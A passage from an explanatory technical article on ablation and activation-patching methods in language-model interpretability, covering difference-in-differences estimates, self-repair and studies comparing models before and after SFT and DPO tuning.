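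Li and Janson prove that no replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the constant $a^*$. The expected damage from a random replacement, such as a resampled output, is an average over the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Since $a^*$ gives the model no more information about the prompt than zeros or a resampled output would, they attribute all the extra damage from zeroing or resampling to spoofing.

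They tested the methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and MLP. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They interpret this to mean that nearly nine-tenths of the measured effect of zeroing a typical component came from the zeros disrupting later computation.

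The ablation method also changes which components seem important. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods when researchers can construct the altered prompt, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original. The ranking of components by optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.590 for zeroing.

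Li and Janson's argument assumes that a constant contribution is not information. This is literally true, since a constant reveals nothing about the prompt, but the model may still rely on it. In the invented example, zeroing the refusal head would expose a real dependence that Li and Janson would attribute to spoofing. Their loss also compares the ablated model's outputs with the intact model's rather than with the right answers, so a large gap means that the outputs changed a lot, perhaps for the better.

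A DiD cancels spoofing only if the false information does equal harm in both conditions. Huang ablated heads with zeros, and equal harm is doubtful for tasks as different as Huang's copying and addition. A matched control removes some of the spoofing, because the control heads also output zeros when ablated. It removes too little if the chosen heads normally make larger constant contributions than the control heads, because zeroing the chosen heads then disturbs the residual stream more. Fitting an optimal constant to each task reduces spoofing in both, but the two tasks then receive different interventions.

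In a small test from 2026, whether ablating a head raised or lowered a feature's activity depended on the ablation method. A researcher working alone trained a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into thousands of separate features) on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The researcher picked a feature that was active when a word recurred, and ablated heads in the same layer to find its source. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7%. For a second head, zeroing cut the activity by 12% and mean replacement raised it by 1%. With the second head as the control, the DiD is a 45-point cut under zeroing and a 6-point rise under mean replacement, so subtracting the control does not remove the disagreement between the two methods.

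The test covered only one layer of one model on artificial sequences, and the researcher did not try resampling. Ablating the second head lowered a different feature by about 30% with both methods, so they agreed in that case. Still, anyone who had used only zero ablation would have reported a clear link between one head and one feature.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A head affects the model's answer by two routes: directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through how later layers respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these routes with definitions from the study of causality. Write $z$ for the head's normal output, $\tilde z$ for its replacement, $m(z)$ for the later components' response to it, and $Y$ for the score. With the sign used here, intact minus ablated, the three effects are

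$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(z, m(z)) - Y(\tilde z, m(\tilde z)) \\
\text{direct} &= Y(z, m(z)) - Y(\tilde z, m(z)) \\
\text{indirect} &= Y(z, m(z)) - Y(z, m(\tilde z))
\end{aligned}$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of replacing a head's output. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the intact model, then subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and adds the replacement. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher replaces the output where the head produces it, runs the later layers on the changed stream, and then swaps the head's original output back into the final residual stream.

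In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that turns an item in a series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". In 128 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, they found the places where ablating the head made the model's predictions worse. They then calculated how much of the total loss came from places where the next token continued a series.

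| Effect measured | Share with mean ablation | Share with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Each percentage is a share of a different total, so the direct and indirect figures do not add up to the figure for the total effect. The rest of each total came from other behaviour, such as completing acronyms, or from places that fitted none of Gould and colleagues' categories. They take the low indirect share as some evidence that the head's influence on later layers matters little for continuing a series. But the share does not measure the size of the effect, and if the head's indirect effects were large overall, 6.5% of them could exceed 38.2% of its direct effects.

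Mean ablation and resampling agree much better here than in Li and Janson's test, possibly because Gould and colleagues report shares. Shares would stay the same if one method exaggerated every loss by the same factor.

A DiD can use any of the three effects if all four cells use the same one. Comparing direct effects between a base model and a tuned one shows whether the head's own contribution to the answer changed. Comparing total effects also includes any change in how later layers respond. Direct effects are of little use for early heads, such as most of Huang's copying heads, because McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

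### When later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts in a seven-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a component could also break later components that depend on it. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely.

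When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, later layers made up for the loss, which they named the Hydra effect. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 add more to the logit of the right answer than they did in the intact model. Late MLPs lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted this token was missing.

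To measure the compensation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in what every later layer contributed directly:

$$C_k = \sum_{\ell\ \text{after}\ k}\left(D_\ell^{\,\text{layer } k \text{ ablated}} - D_\ell^{\,\text{intact}}\right)$$

where $D_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s direct contribution to the logit. In the middle of the network, compensation restored about 70% of the loss. A layer that directly contributed 2.0 would thus have a total effect of only about 0.6. The compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect, and at layer 23 of 32 a straight line between the two explained 92% of the variance.

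Earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested that such backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They studied whole attention layers on one kind of prompt, so the 70% may not apply to single heads or other tasks.

A model may partly compensate for an ablation without a backup component. It rescales the residual stream before using it, so removing a large term usually increases the effect of the remaining terms. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) treats this rescaling as one source of self-repair, alongside changes in later heads and MLPs.

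More recent work suggests that layers partly cancel one another even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tended to write a vector partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. By comparison, two random vectors of 4,096 numbers each would almost never have a similarity below −0.1.

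Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the strength of the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction, which would make the layer's total effect smaller than its direct effect. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Many ablation studies use GPT-2, where compensation may be a poor guide to compensation in Llama.

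Compensation cancels in a DiD only if later layers restore the same absolute amount in both models, not just the same proportion. Suppose a head's direct effect is 2.0 in a tuned model and 1.0 in its base model, and later layers restore 70% in both. The total effects are 0.6 and 0.3, so the DiD is 0.3, although the direct effects differ by 1.0. If the direct effect is instead 1.0 in both models, but later layers restore 70% in the tuned model and 50% in the base model, the total effects are 0.3 and 0.5, so the DiD is −0.2 rather than 0.

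A base model and the model tuned from it may compensate for an ablation in similar ways. Patrawala and colleagues found that the corrections between layers develop during pretraining. In OLMo 7B they were absent 5% of the way through and visible by 21%. The pattern also persists in instruction-tuned models. But it may not be equally strong before and after tuning, so researchers would have to measure its strength for each pair of models.

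### Two heads that do the same job

In the extreme case, another head compensates fully for the ablated one. Suppose head A adds 2.5 to a margin in both a base model and a tuned one, and tuning has changed a later head, B, so that it adds 2.5 whenever A's contribution is missing.

| Heads ablated | Margin in the base model | Margin in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A | 0.5 | 3.0 |
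| B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the tuned model, ablating head A or head B alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the margin by 2.5. Someone who tested heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is 2.5. This is a DiD because it equals the effect of ablating A when B is already ablated (2.5) minus the effect when B is present (0).

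Ablating head A alone gives a DiD between the two models of 0 − 2.5, or −2.5. This correctly shows that the base model depends on A and the tuned model does not. It does not show that tuning reduced A's direct effect, which is 2.5 in both models. Ablating both heads together gives a DiD of zero.

Finding B is difficult because Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, and a backup may involve more than two heads. Bair and colleagues' regression, which treats interactions as noise, would give little or no weight to a head and its backup unless its random subsets often removed both.

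Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured how far real effects depart from adding up. They studied gender bias in GPT-2 small by replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a prompt that changes the gender. For example, they ran the model on "The nurse said that" and inserted values recorded on "The man said that". For each pair of components they calculated

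$$\text{effect}(i \text{ and } j) - \text{effect}(i) - \text{effect}(j)$$

For pairs of MLP layers, the result ranged from about −37 to +11 on the bias score. A positive value means the two interventions do more together than their separate effects would suggest, as with heads A and B. A negative value can arise when either intervention alone produces most of the change. For pairs of attention heads in three layers, tested on a different set of sentences, the values ranged only from −0.0004 to 0.0048.

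Departures like these may partly reflect the choice of scale. If a bias score is the ratio of two pronouns' probabilities, two interventions whose effects add exactly on the margin will multiply in the ratio. The choice of scale less easily explains another result from Yan and colleagues, who selected groups of MLP neurons both by ranking neurons on their individual effects and by optimising the whole group together. If effects on the margin added up, the neurons with the largest individual effects would form the best group for any one prompt, whether the score was a margin or a ratio.

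| Largest share of neurons allowed | Bias score, neurons ranked singly | Bias score, neurons chosen together |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 30 | 48 |
| 5% | 85 | 146 |
| 10% | 127 | 1,320 |
| 15% | 141 | 8,655 |

The gap widens sharply as the groups grow, which suggests that interactions matter more when researchers intervene on many components at once. Some of the gap could come from averaging a ratio over prompts, because a few extreme prompts can dominate the average. In DistilGPT2, the neurons ranked one at a time did slightly better at the smallest group size, 15 against 12. These experiments insert activity from another prompt, so zeroing the same neurons might produce different interactions.

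Matched controls help account for interactions among heads only if the researcher ablates each control set as a group. The comparison then removes the interactions typical of random heads but keeps those specific to the chosen heads, which arguably belong in the estimate.

### Removing a part or training without it

To learn what a model would have been like if it had never had the component, researchers have to train another model without it. Papers on network architecture often call this an ablation too, but it can give very different results from removing the component after training.

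*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compared removing long-range blocks from trained convolutional networks with training networks that never had them. Convolutional networks compute each output from a limited window of nearby positions, and the long-range blocks, which came later in the network, widened that window from 9 positions to 2,049. The networks read 4,096 positions along a simulated chromosome and labelled each one by which of two populations it came from.

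| Normalisation | Accuracy lost by removing the blocks (points) | Accuracy lost by training without them (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Within each position | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Fixed statistics from training | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Along the sequence, each channel separately | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Along the sequence, channels in groups | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

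The two estimates differ by a factor of more than nine only when normalisation runs along the sequence. A layer that normalises this way subtracts the mean of the whole sequence and divides by its standard deviation, so every position receives a summary of all the others. The labels came in long runs, and often one label covered the whole sequence, so this summary was nearly enough to get the answer right without a wide window.

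The long-range blocks contained some of these normalisation layers, so removing the blocks from a trained network also removed part of the summary, and the remaining weights could not adjust. A network trained without the blocks learned to use the summary from its remaining normalisation layers. The loss after ablation therefore came from removing part of the summary without retraining, rather than from removing the blocks' long range.

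Subtracting one kind of network's ablation effect from the other's would not have exposed the problem. Measured by ablation, the blocks contribute 43.7 points with normalisation within each position and 41.0 with grouped normalisation along the sequence, a DiD of 2.7. Measured by retraining, they contribute 37.4 and 4.5 points, a DiD of 32.9, which is about 12 times as large.

Comparing tasks by ablation alone would have led to the opposite error, suggesting that hard tasks depend much more on long-range blocks than easy ones do. When Tian removed fewer blocks from networks with normalisation along the sequence, the ablated networks kept 79% of their above-chance accuracy on the easiest version of the task and 28% on the hardest. Retrained networks kept 97% and 90%. The gap was 51 points with ablation and 7 with retraining.

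The factor of nine does not carry over to transformers. They normalise each token separately, so their normalisation layers pass no information between positions, and attention already lets each position draw on distant ones. When Tian trained a transformer on a similar labelling task, the choice of normalisation changed its accuracy by at most a quarter of a point. That experiment did not compare ablation with retraining, so it cannot be used to estimate how much the two would differ in a transformer.

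A trained network's other weights developed with the removed part in place, and this does carry over to language models. Even without a summary along the sequence, ablation hurt performance 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as retraining, which Tian attributes to adaptation and compensation. This factor could be quite different for attention heads in a language model. A DiD of ablation effects equals a DiD of retraining effects only if the gap between the two methods is the same in both conditions.

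### What a removal test can still answer

An ablation can test a limited kind of necessity, namely whether this trained model, with all its other parts in place, needs the component's normal output to behave as it does on these prompts. The measured effect includes any compensation by other components. Someone who wants to know whether disabling a head would make a chatbot stop refusing dangerous requests needs this total effect. For that purpose, it doesn't matter what the head contributes in the intact model or whether another training run could have done without it.

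Tian likewise recommends retraining only when removing a component also removes something else that the network could have obtained another way. Tian considers ablation the right test when it removes the component alone. Retraining a large language model for every head would in any case take far too much compute.

An ablation is more informative when its effect is large. If it damages the behaviour under several replacement values, and much more than group ablations of matched heads do, that is strong evidence that the model depends on the component. A null result is weaker evidence, and McGrath and colleagues warn that a network may best withstand the loss of its more important components. A researcher who finds no effect can also measure the component's direct effect, which would have revealed head A in the tuned model.

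## Comparing models before and after preference tuning

Ablating a head can show that a preference-tuned model depends on it, but the model may have depended on it just as much before tuning. To find out what tuning changed, researchers repeat the ablation on the untuned model, or undo part of the tuning and see which behaviours disappear.

### Four ways to undo preference tuning

Going back to the previous checkpoint undoes the whole tuning stage, but it doesn't show which parts of the network the tuning worked through. Zhou instead restores the earlier weights in only some layers.

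Researchers can also scale down the change in the weights. With $W_0$ for the weights before preference tuning and $W_1$ for the weights after it, they run the model with

$$W(\alpha) = W_0 + \alpha\,(W_1 - W_0)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. A researcher can ablate a head at several values in between to see whether its effect grows steadily with $\alpha$. But a network's behaviour is not proportional to its weights, so halving the weight change may remove nearly all of a behaviour or hardly any of it, and no training run produced the halfway model.

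The last method, activation patching between models, changes no weights. The researcher runs both models on the same tokens, records a layer's output in one, and inserts it into the other. Patching from the earlier model into the tuned one removes part of the tuning's effect, which tests whether the new behaviour depends on that part. Patching from the tuned model into the earlier one tests whether the tuned activations are enough to produce the new behaviour.

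Restoring a layer's weights and patching its output can give quite different results. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the layer's computation before and after tuning, and $x_0$ and $x_1$ the inputs it receives in the two models. Tuning changes the layer's output by

$$f_1(x_1) - f_0(x_0) = \left[f_1(x_1) - f_0(x_1)\right] + \left[f_0(x_1) - f_0(x_0)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the layer's own new weights, and the second is the effect of changes in earlier layers. Restoring only this layer's weights removes the first bracket, while patching in the layer's output from before tuning removes both. Patching can therefore have a large effect at a layer that tuning barely altered, if the layers before it changed.

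### Why the starting checkpoint matters

A released chat model differs from its base model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as preference tuning, and SFT may account for most of the difference. In the invented example with four prompts, ablating a head lowered the margin by 0.2 in the base model and 1.5 in the tuned model. If the developer also released the post-SFT checkpoint, and the same ablation lowered its margin by 1.4, then SFT would account for 1.2 of the 1.3 difference.

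| Checkpoint | Ablation effect | Change from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2 | |
| After SFT | 1.4 | +1.2 |
| After preference tuning | 1.5 | +0.1 |

The DiD of 1.3 between the first and last models is correct for all the training stages combined. Attributing it to preference tuning alone would make that stage's contribution look 13 times as large as it is. Comparing consecutive checkpoints gives a separate DiD for each stage, and these add up to the total.

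Comparing consecutive checkpoints also makes the parallel trends assumption more plausible. SFT trains the model on the format in which users' questions arrive, and preference tuning keeps that format. The format is unfamiliar to a base model, so removing a head may do a different amount of general damage in the base model than in the later checkpoints.

Preference tuning added the +0.1 to a model that had already been through SFT, and it might have added more to one that had not. The later checkpoint has also had more training, which could explain part of the +0.1. To check for this, a researcher could continue SFT on the preferred answers for the same number of steps and use that model as the comparison. The DiD would then isolate the effect of learning from comparisons between better and worse answers.

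### Ablating the same layers before and after DPO

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ablated the same attention layers in Llama-3-8B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). They tested the 32-layer model on 300 questions from ConFiQA, in which a passage contradicts what the model is likely to have learned in pretraining. For instance, one passage names Kering as the owner of Arsenal Football Club, while the model may have learned that the owner is Kroenke Sports & Entertainment. DPO had trained the model to answer from the passage.

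To score an answer, Zhang and colleagues take the logit of each of its tokens, subtract the logit of the strongest competing token, and average the results. The margin is the score for the passage's answer minus the score for the remembered one. They then set the output of one whole attention layer to zero and measure the margin again. In the Arsenal example, the starting model correctly followed the passage and answered "Kering", even though some layers lowered the margin. Removing layer 30 reduced the margin by 1.8 (an effect of +1.8), while removing layer 1 raised it by 6.8 (an effect of −6.8).

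For one layer and one question, the change due to DPO is

$$d = \left(M^{\text{DPO}}_{\text{intact}} - M^{\text{DPO}}_{\text{ablated}}\right) - \left(M^{\text{start}}_{\text{intact}} - M^{\text{start}}_{\text{ablated}}\right)$$

where $M$ is the margin. This is a DiD with the starting model as the comparison. The 32 layers and 300 questions give 9,600 such values. Zhang and colleagues took the absolute value of each and averaged them, which gave 1.00 margin unit, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.04. The sign of a layer's average effect changed in 8 of the 32 layers.

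The starting model, labelled "SFT", is Meta's released Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had probably already gone through preference tuning. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a further, specialised round of DPO rather than the effect of preference tuning on a model that has never had any.

### Absolute changes are never negative

The average of 1.00 is hard to interpret because an average of absolute values is above zero even when the changes have no consistent direction. In this invented example, DPO does not alter the layer's average effect at all:

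| Question | Effect before DPO | Effect after DPO | DiD | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

More generally, if the DiDs follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their average absolute value is

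$$E|d| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

A standard deviation of 1.25 would be enough to produce the reported figure even if no layer's average effect had changed. The confidence interval cannot rule this out, because resampling absolute values never gives an interval that includes zero unless every value is nearly zero.

Noise here means changes that any further training would have caused. It is not measurement error, because running the same model on the same question gives essentially the same margin each time. Even between two DPO runs that differ only in random seed, the average absolute difference would be above zero. That figure, or one from a model trained on pairs with randomly assigned preferences, would be a suitable baseline. The researcher should not simply subtract the baseline from the total, because if the two sources of change are independent and normal with means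 of zero, the squares of their average absolute sizes add. A total of 1.00 and a baseline of 0.80 would then leave 0.60.

Averaging over questions before taking the absolute value largely avoids the problem. With a standard deviation of 1.25 and 300 questions, the absolute value of the average change for a layer with no true change would be only about 0.06 on average. A researcher could also use half the questions to find the sign of each layer's change, then multiply the average change on the other half by that sign. Noise would then average out to zero.

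A change in the scale of the logits is a separate problem. DPO strengthened the model's preference for the passage, raising the share of answers that contained the passage's version from 59% to 89%. If DPO did this partly by enlarging the differences between logits, every layer's effect would grow in proportion. Layer 14 had an average absolute effect of 1.09 in the starting model, so doubling its effects would change them by an average of 1.09 in absolute terms, without any reorganisation of the model.

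The eight sign reversals are better evidence that DPO reorganised the layers, because multiplying every effect by the same positive number cannot change a sign. But some of the reversals may be small. In the starting model, 10 of the 32 layers had confidence intervals that included zero. Layer 14's average effect of +0.07 was only about one standard error from zero, so another 300 questions might have given it the opposite sign.

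Some layers still worked against the passage's answer after DPO. The number of layers with intervals entirely below zero rose from four to eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO can weaken opposing effects but is not guaranteed to remove them.

"Opposing" describes a layer's effect on this particular preference, and an opposing layer can contain useful knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues ablated one opposing head in the starting model, some answers switched from the truth to the passage's false claim. For example, the intact model correctly answered that Tim Burton directed the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*, but the ablated model gave the passage's answer, Tim Story. The researchers picked ten such cases by hand from 866 questions, so the cases illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

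### A few toxic neurons or many small shifts

Researchers disagree about whether preference tuning works through a few parts of a model or through small changes nearly everywhere. The best-documented case is using DPO to make a model produce less toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect mainly to lower activity in a few "toxic neurons". *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), which Lee co-wrote, argues that this explanation is incomplete.

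A neuron in an MLP layer has a vector that it adds to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that varies with the text. Writing $m_i$ for the activation and $v_i$ for the vector, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

Yang and colleagues trained a probe to find a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text. They defined toxic neurons as the 256 whose vectors point most nearly in that direction. They applied DPO directly to four base models, so SFT cannot account for the results. They then patched the neurons' average post-DPO activations into the pre-DPO model and used a classifier to score the toxicity of its output.

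The share of DPO's effect that a patch reproduces is

$$\text{share} = \frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

where $T$ is the average toxicity score. For the toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium, this is (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or 0.080 / 0.335, which is 23.9%. The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share | Four groups patched | Share |
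|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 | 121.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 93.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 116.8% |

The "four groups" divide neurons by whether their vectors point towards or away from the toxic direction and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Together, they contain all the neurons whose contribution to the toxic direction fell during DPO, and only those. Yang and colleagues found that these made up 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons.

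This explains how a patch can reproduce more than 100% of DPO's effect. Suppose DPO lowers the toxic contribution of some neurons by 10 units in total and raises that of the others by 6. The net reduction is 4, but patching only the first set gives a reduction of 10, which is 250% of the net effect, so these percentages can't be read as parts of a whole. Yang and colleagues give the same explanation, and when they patched only the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, the scores rose.

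The high shares support the account less strongly than they appear to, because Yang and colleagues chose the neurons for having moved in the helpful direction. The patch also lowered a measure of how closely the model's text matched Wikipedia sentences. This measure fell by 5% to 12% in the four models, whereas DPO itself barely changed it. Some of the fall in toxicity may therefore come from poorer text.

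Holding a neuron at its average activation would also remove its normal variation between prompts. A control could hold the same neurons at their averages from before DPO. Subtracting the control's effect would give a difference-in-differences estimate that isolates the effect of the shift in the averages.

The evidence against the toxic neurons as a full explanation is more direct, since patching them left at least three-quarters of the effect unexplained in every model. They may still matter much more than typical neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, the 256 toxic neurons are equal to less than half a percent of the 57,501 neurons in the four groups, yet patching them had a fifth of the effect of patching the four groups. Patching 256 random neurons would show how unusual this is. The toxic neurons may thus include some of the most influential ones but have a smaller combined effect than the original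 account implies.

### One middle layer in Llama-3.2-1B

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues for a much more local account. The study compared the base version of Llama-3.2-1B with its released instruct version on 80 pairs of answers, each with one answer that people preferred and one they rejected. It measured the margin between them, which is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Patching activations from the instruct model into the base model, one layer at a time, raised the margin most in the middle of the network, and the largest increase came at layer 8 of 16.

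Chaudhury describes the instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, but labels the patching direction "DPO→Base" in a figure. Either way, the base and instruct models are too far apart in training for a comparison to isolate the effect of preference tuning. The localised effect might come from learning the chat format, for instance.

The 80 pairs are also a small sample for picking the largest of 16 effects. Chaudhury gives no confidence intervals for the layers and did not choose the layer on one set of pairs, then test it on another. A peak at layer 8 does not show that tuning changed layer 8. If the patched "hidden states" are the residual stream, which is what the term usually means, they also carry the changes from all earlier layers.

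Patching in the opposite direction is more informative about removal. Inserting the base model's activations into the instruct model changed the margin very little, which Chaudhury takes as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction. But if the instruct model depended on a bottleneck in one middle layer, replacing that layer's activations with the base model's should have removed much of its preference. The result fits better with a model whose other layers can produce the preference on their own.

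Chaudhury also used lasso, the regression method that Bair and colleagues used for heads, to predict the size of the patching effect from how far each layer's activations had moved. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. Lasso tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and movements in neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated. The coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger movements in layer 8 predicted smaller gains.

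In a last experiment, patching in a four-component approximation of the activations reproduced nearly the full effect, averaging 161.6 compared with 160.3. This suggests that the useful part of the activations has few dimensions. However, the experiment concerns layer 9, and the paper gives the four components' share of the variance as about 15% in one place but reports a variance ratio of 0.986 in another.

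Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers only one pair of models and part of one dataset. The result is a reason to look for localisation in other models, but it only weakly challenges the evidence from Yang and colleagues, who tested four models on 1,199 prompts and compared checkpoints separated only by DPO training.

### Imitating a change is easier than locating it

The local and distributed accounts can both seem right because a small intervention can have a similar effect to a widespread change. Zhang and colleagues trained vectors totalling 1,024 numbers and added them to the outputs of eight heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without changing the model's weights. The share of answers containing the passage's version rose from 59.4% to 82.5%, compared with 88.9% after DPO. The vectors reproduced 78% of DPO's gain, although DPO had changed the effects of layers throughout the network.

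Yang and colleagues found something similar when they subtracted the toxic direction from the last layer's residual stream. In GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.310, a reduction 70% as large as DPO's. This result does not imply that DPO changed only the last layer.

A patch from the tuned model into the earlier one has the same weakness as evidence, since it shows only that a local change is enough to produce the behaviour. To show that tuning acted locally, a researcher would also need to restore the same few parts of the tuned model to their earlier activations or weights and find that most of the gain disappeared. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen parts should remove much less of the gain. The difference-in-differences estimate would be the gain lost by restoring the chosen parts minus the gain lost by restoring the random ones.

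Such a test has to specify its units, such as layers or neurons, because an effect can be concentrated in one layer but spread over thousands of neurons within it. A study of layers that finds a concentrated effect and a study of neurons that finds a diffuse one may therefore both be correct. Where the weights changed is a separate question, and Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in almost every matrix.

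### Heads that emerge in post-training

*Thinking Sparks!* looks for attention heads that become important during post-training for mathematical reasoning. This training uses either worked solutions or reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so the results apply to preference tuning only by analogy. Also, the starting models had already been tuned to follow instructions.

The study uses a gradient-based estimate to find the connections between components that most affect each model's output, and calls the resulting network a "circuit". A head counts as emergent if it is in the later model's circuit but not the starting model's. This definition depends on a cutoff, so a small rise in importance can make a head count as emergent. Some heads may also have emerged because the two models received different text. Each circuit used the beginning of that model's own typical answer as the normal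 input and the beginning of the other model's as the altered input.

Circuits were identified every 100 training steps. During SFT, about half the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. During reinforcement learning, heads came and went as the reward fluctuated, and few remained in the final circuit. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed most of these temporary heads.

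To test whether the emergent heads matter, the study zeroed five to ten of them in a model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned from another model's reasoning. As a comparison, it zeroed heads that appear only in the starting model's circuit. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives a DiD between components:

| Test | Points lost without emergent heads | Points lost without starting-model heads | DiD |
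|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.4 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 10.0 | 3.3 | +6.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.5 | 6.5 | −5.0 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 7.2 | 13.2 | −6.0 |

The emergent heads mattered more on two tests and less on the other two, and the average difference-in-differences estimate is −0.2 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 3.4 points is about one problem. In a seven-billion-parameter version, zeroing either the emergent heads or the starting-model heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. These results do not establish that emergent heads are especially necessary for reasoning.

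The ablation method adds to the doubt. In a pilot on AMC with the smaller model, *Thinking Sparks!* replaced the outputs of five emergent heads with their averages, then did the same with five starting-model heads. Both ablations lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50, so the DiD was roughly zero. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of computing a suitable average for long and varied solutions, and for its main results it replaces the outputs with zeros instead.

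That may be the reason, but the two groups may also be equally important. Choosing an ablation method because it separates the groups better makes a difference between them more likely to appear, so reporting results from both methods would be fairer. The study does limit its conclusion to what happens when the heads are completely switched off.

### Instruction heads across the OLMo 2 stages

The developers of the open model OLMo 2 released the base version and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used the seven-billion-parameter version to find out when a model develops heads that turn a written instruction into a representation of the task.

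The researchers used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each head, they recorded its average output on prompts with a useful instruction. They then patched this average into prompts where uninformative text replaced the instruction, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They took the 20 heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs to make a "function vector" for each task. They inserted this vector into the residual stream while the model read an input such as "Egypt" with no instruction. If the vector represents the task, the model should answer "Cairo" more often.

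A function vector's effect is the model's accuracy with the vector minus its accuracy without it, and the change in this effect between two checkpoints is a DiD. Davidson and colleagues found that accuracy with vectors made from instructions rose after SFT and again after DPO, but changed little after the final reinforcement learning. Vectors made from worked examples were already effective in the base model, so the gain was not just a general improvement in how well the method works on tuned models.

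This is some of the clearest evidence that preference tuning has an effect beyond that of SFT. However, the experiment only adds vectors, so researchers would have to ablate these heads at each checkpoint to find out whether the tuned models need them. Davidson and colleagues also chose the 20 heads separately for each model and left out tasks on which a model gave too few correct answers, so the averages for different checkpoints may cover somewhat different heads and tasks.

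In another experiment, they inserted the final model's instruction vectors into the base model. In OLMo 2 and two of the Llama models, this raised the base model's accuracy substantially, almost to the final model's level. In two smaller Llama-3.2 models, it had little effect or made accuracy slightly worse. Where it worked, the base model could already do the task once it had the right vector. Tuning seems to have mainly improved how these models turn an instruction's words into that vector.

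## Exchanging layers between a base model and its tuned descendant

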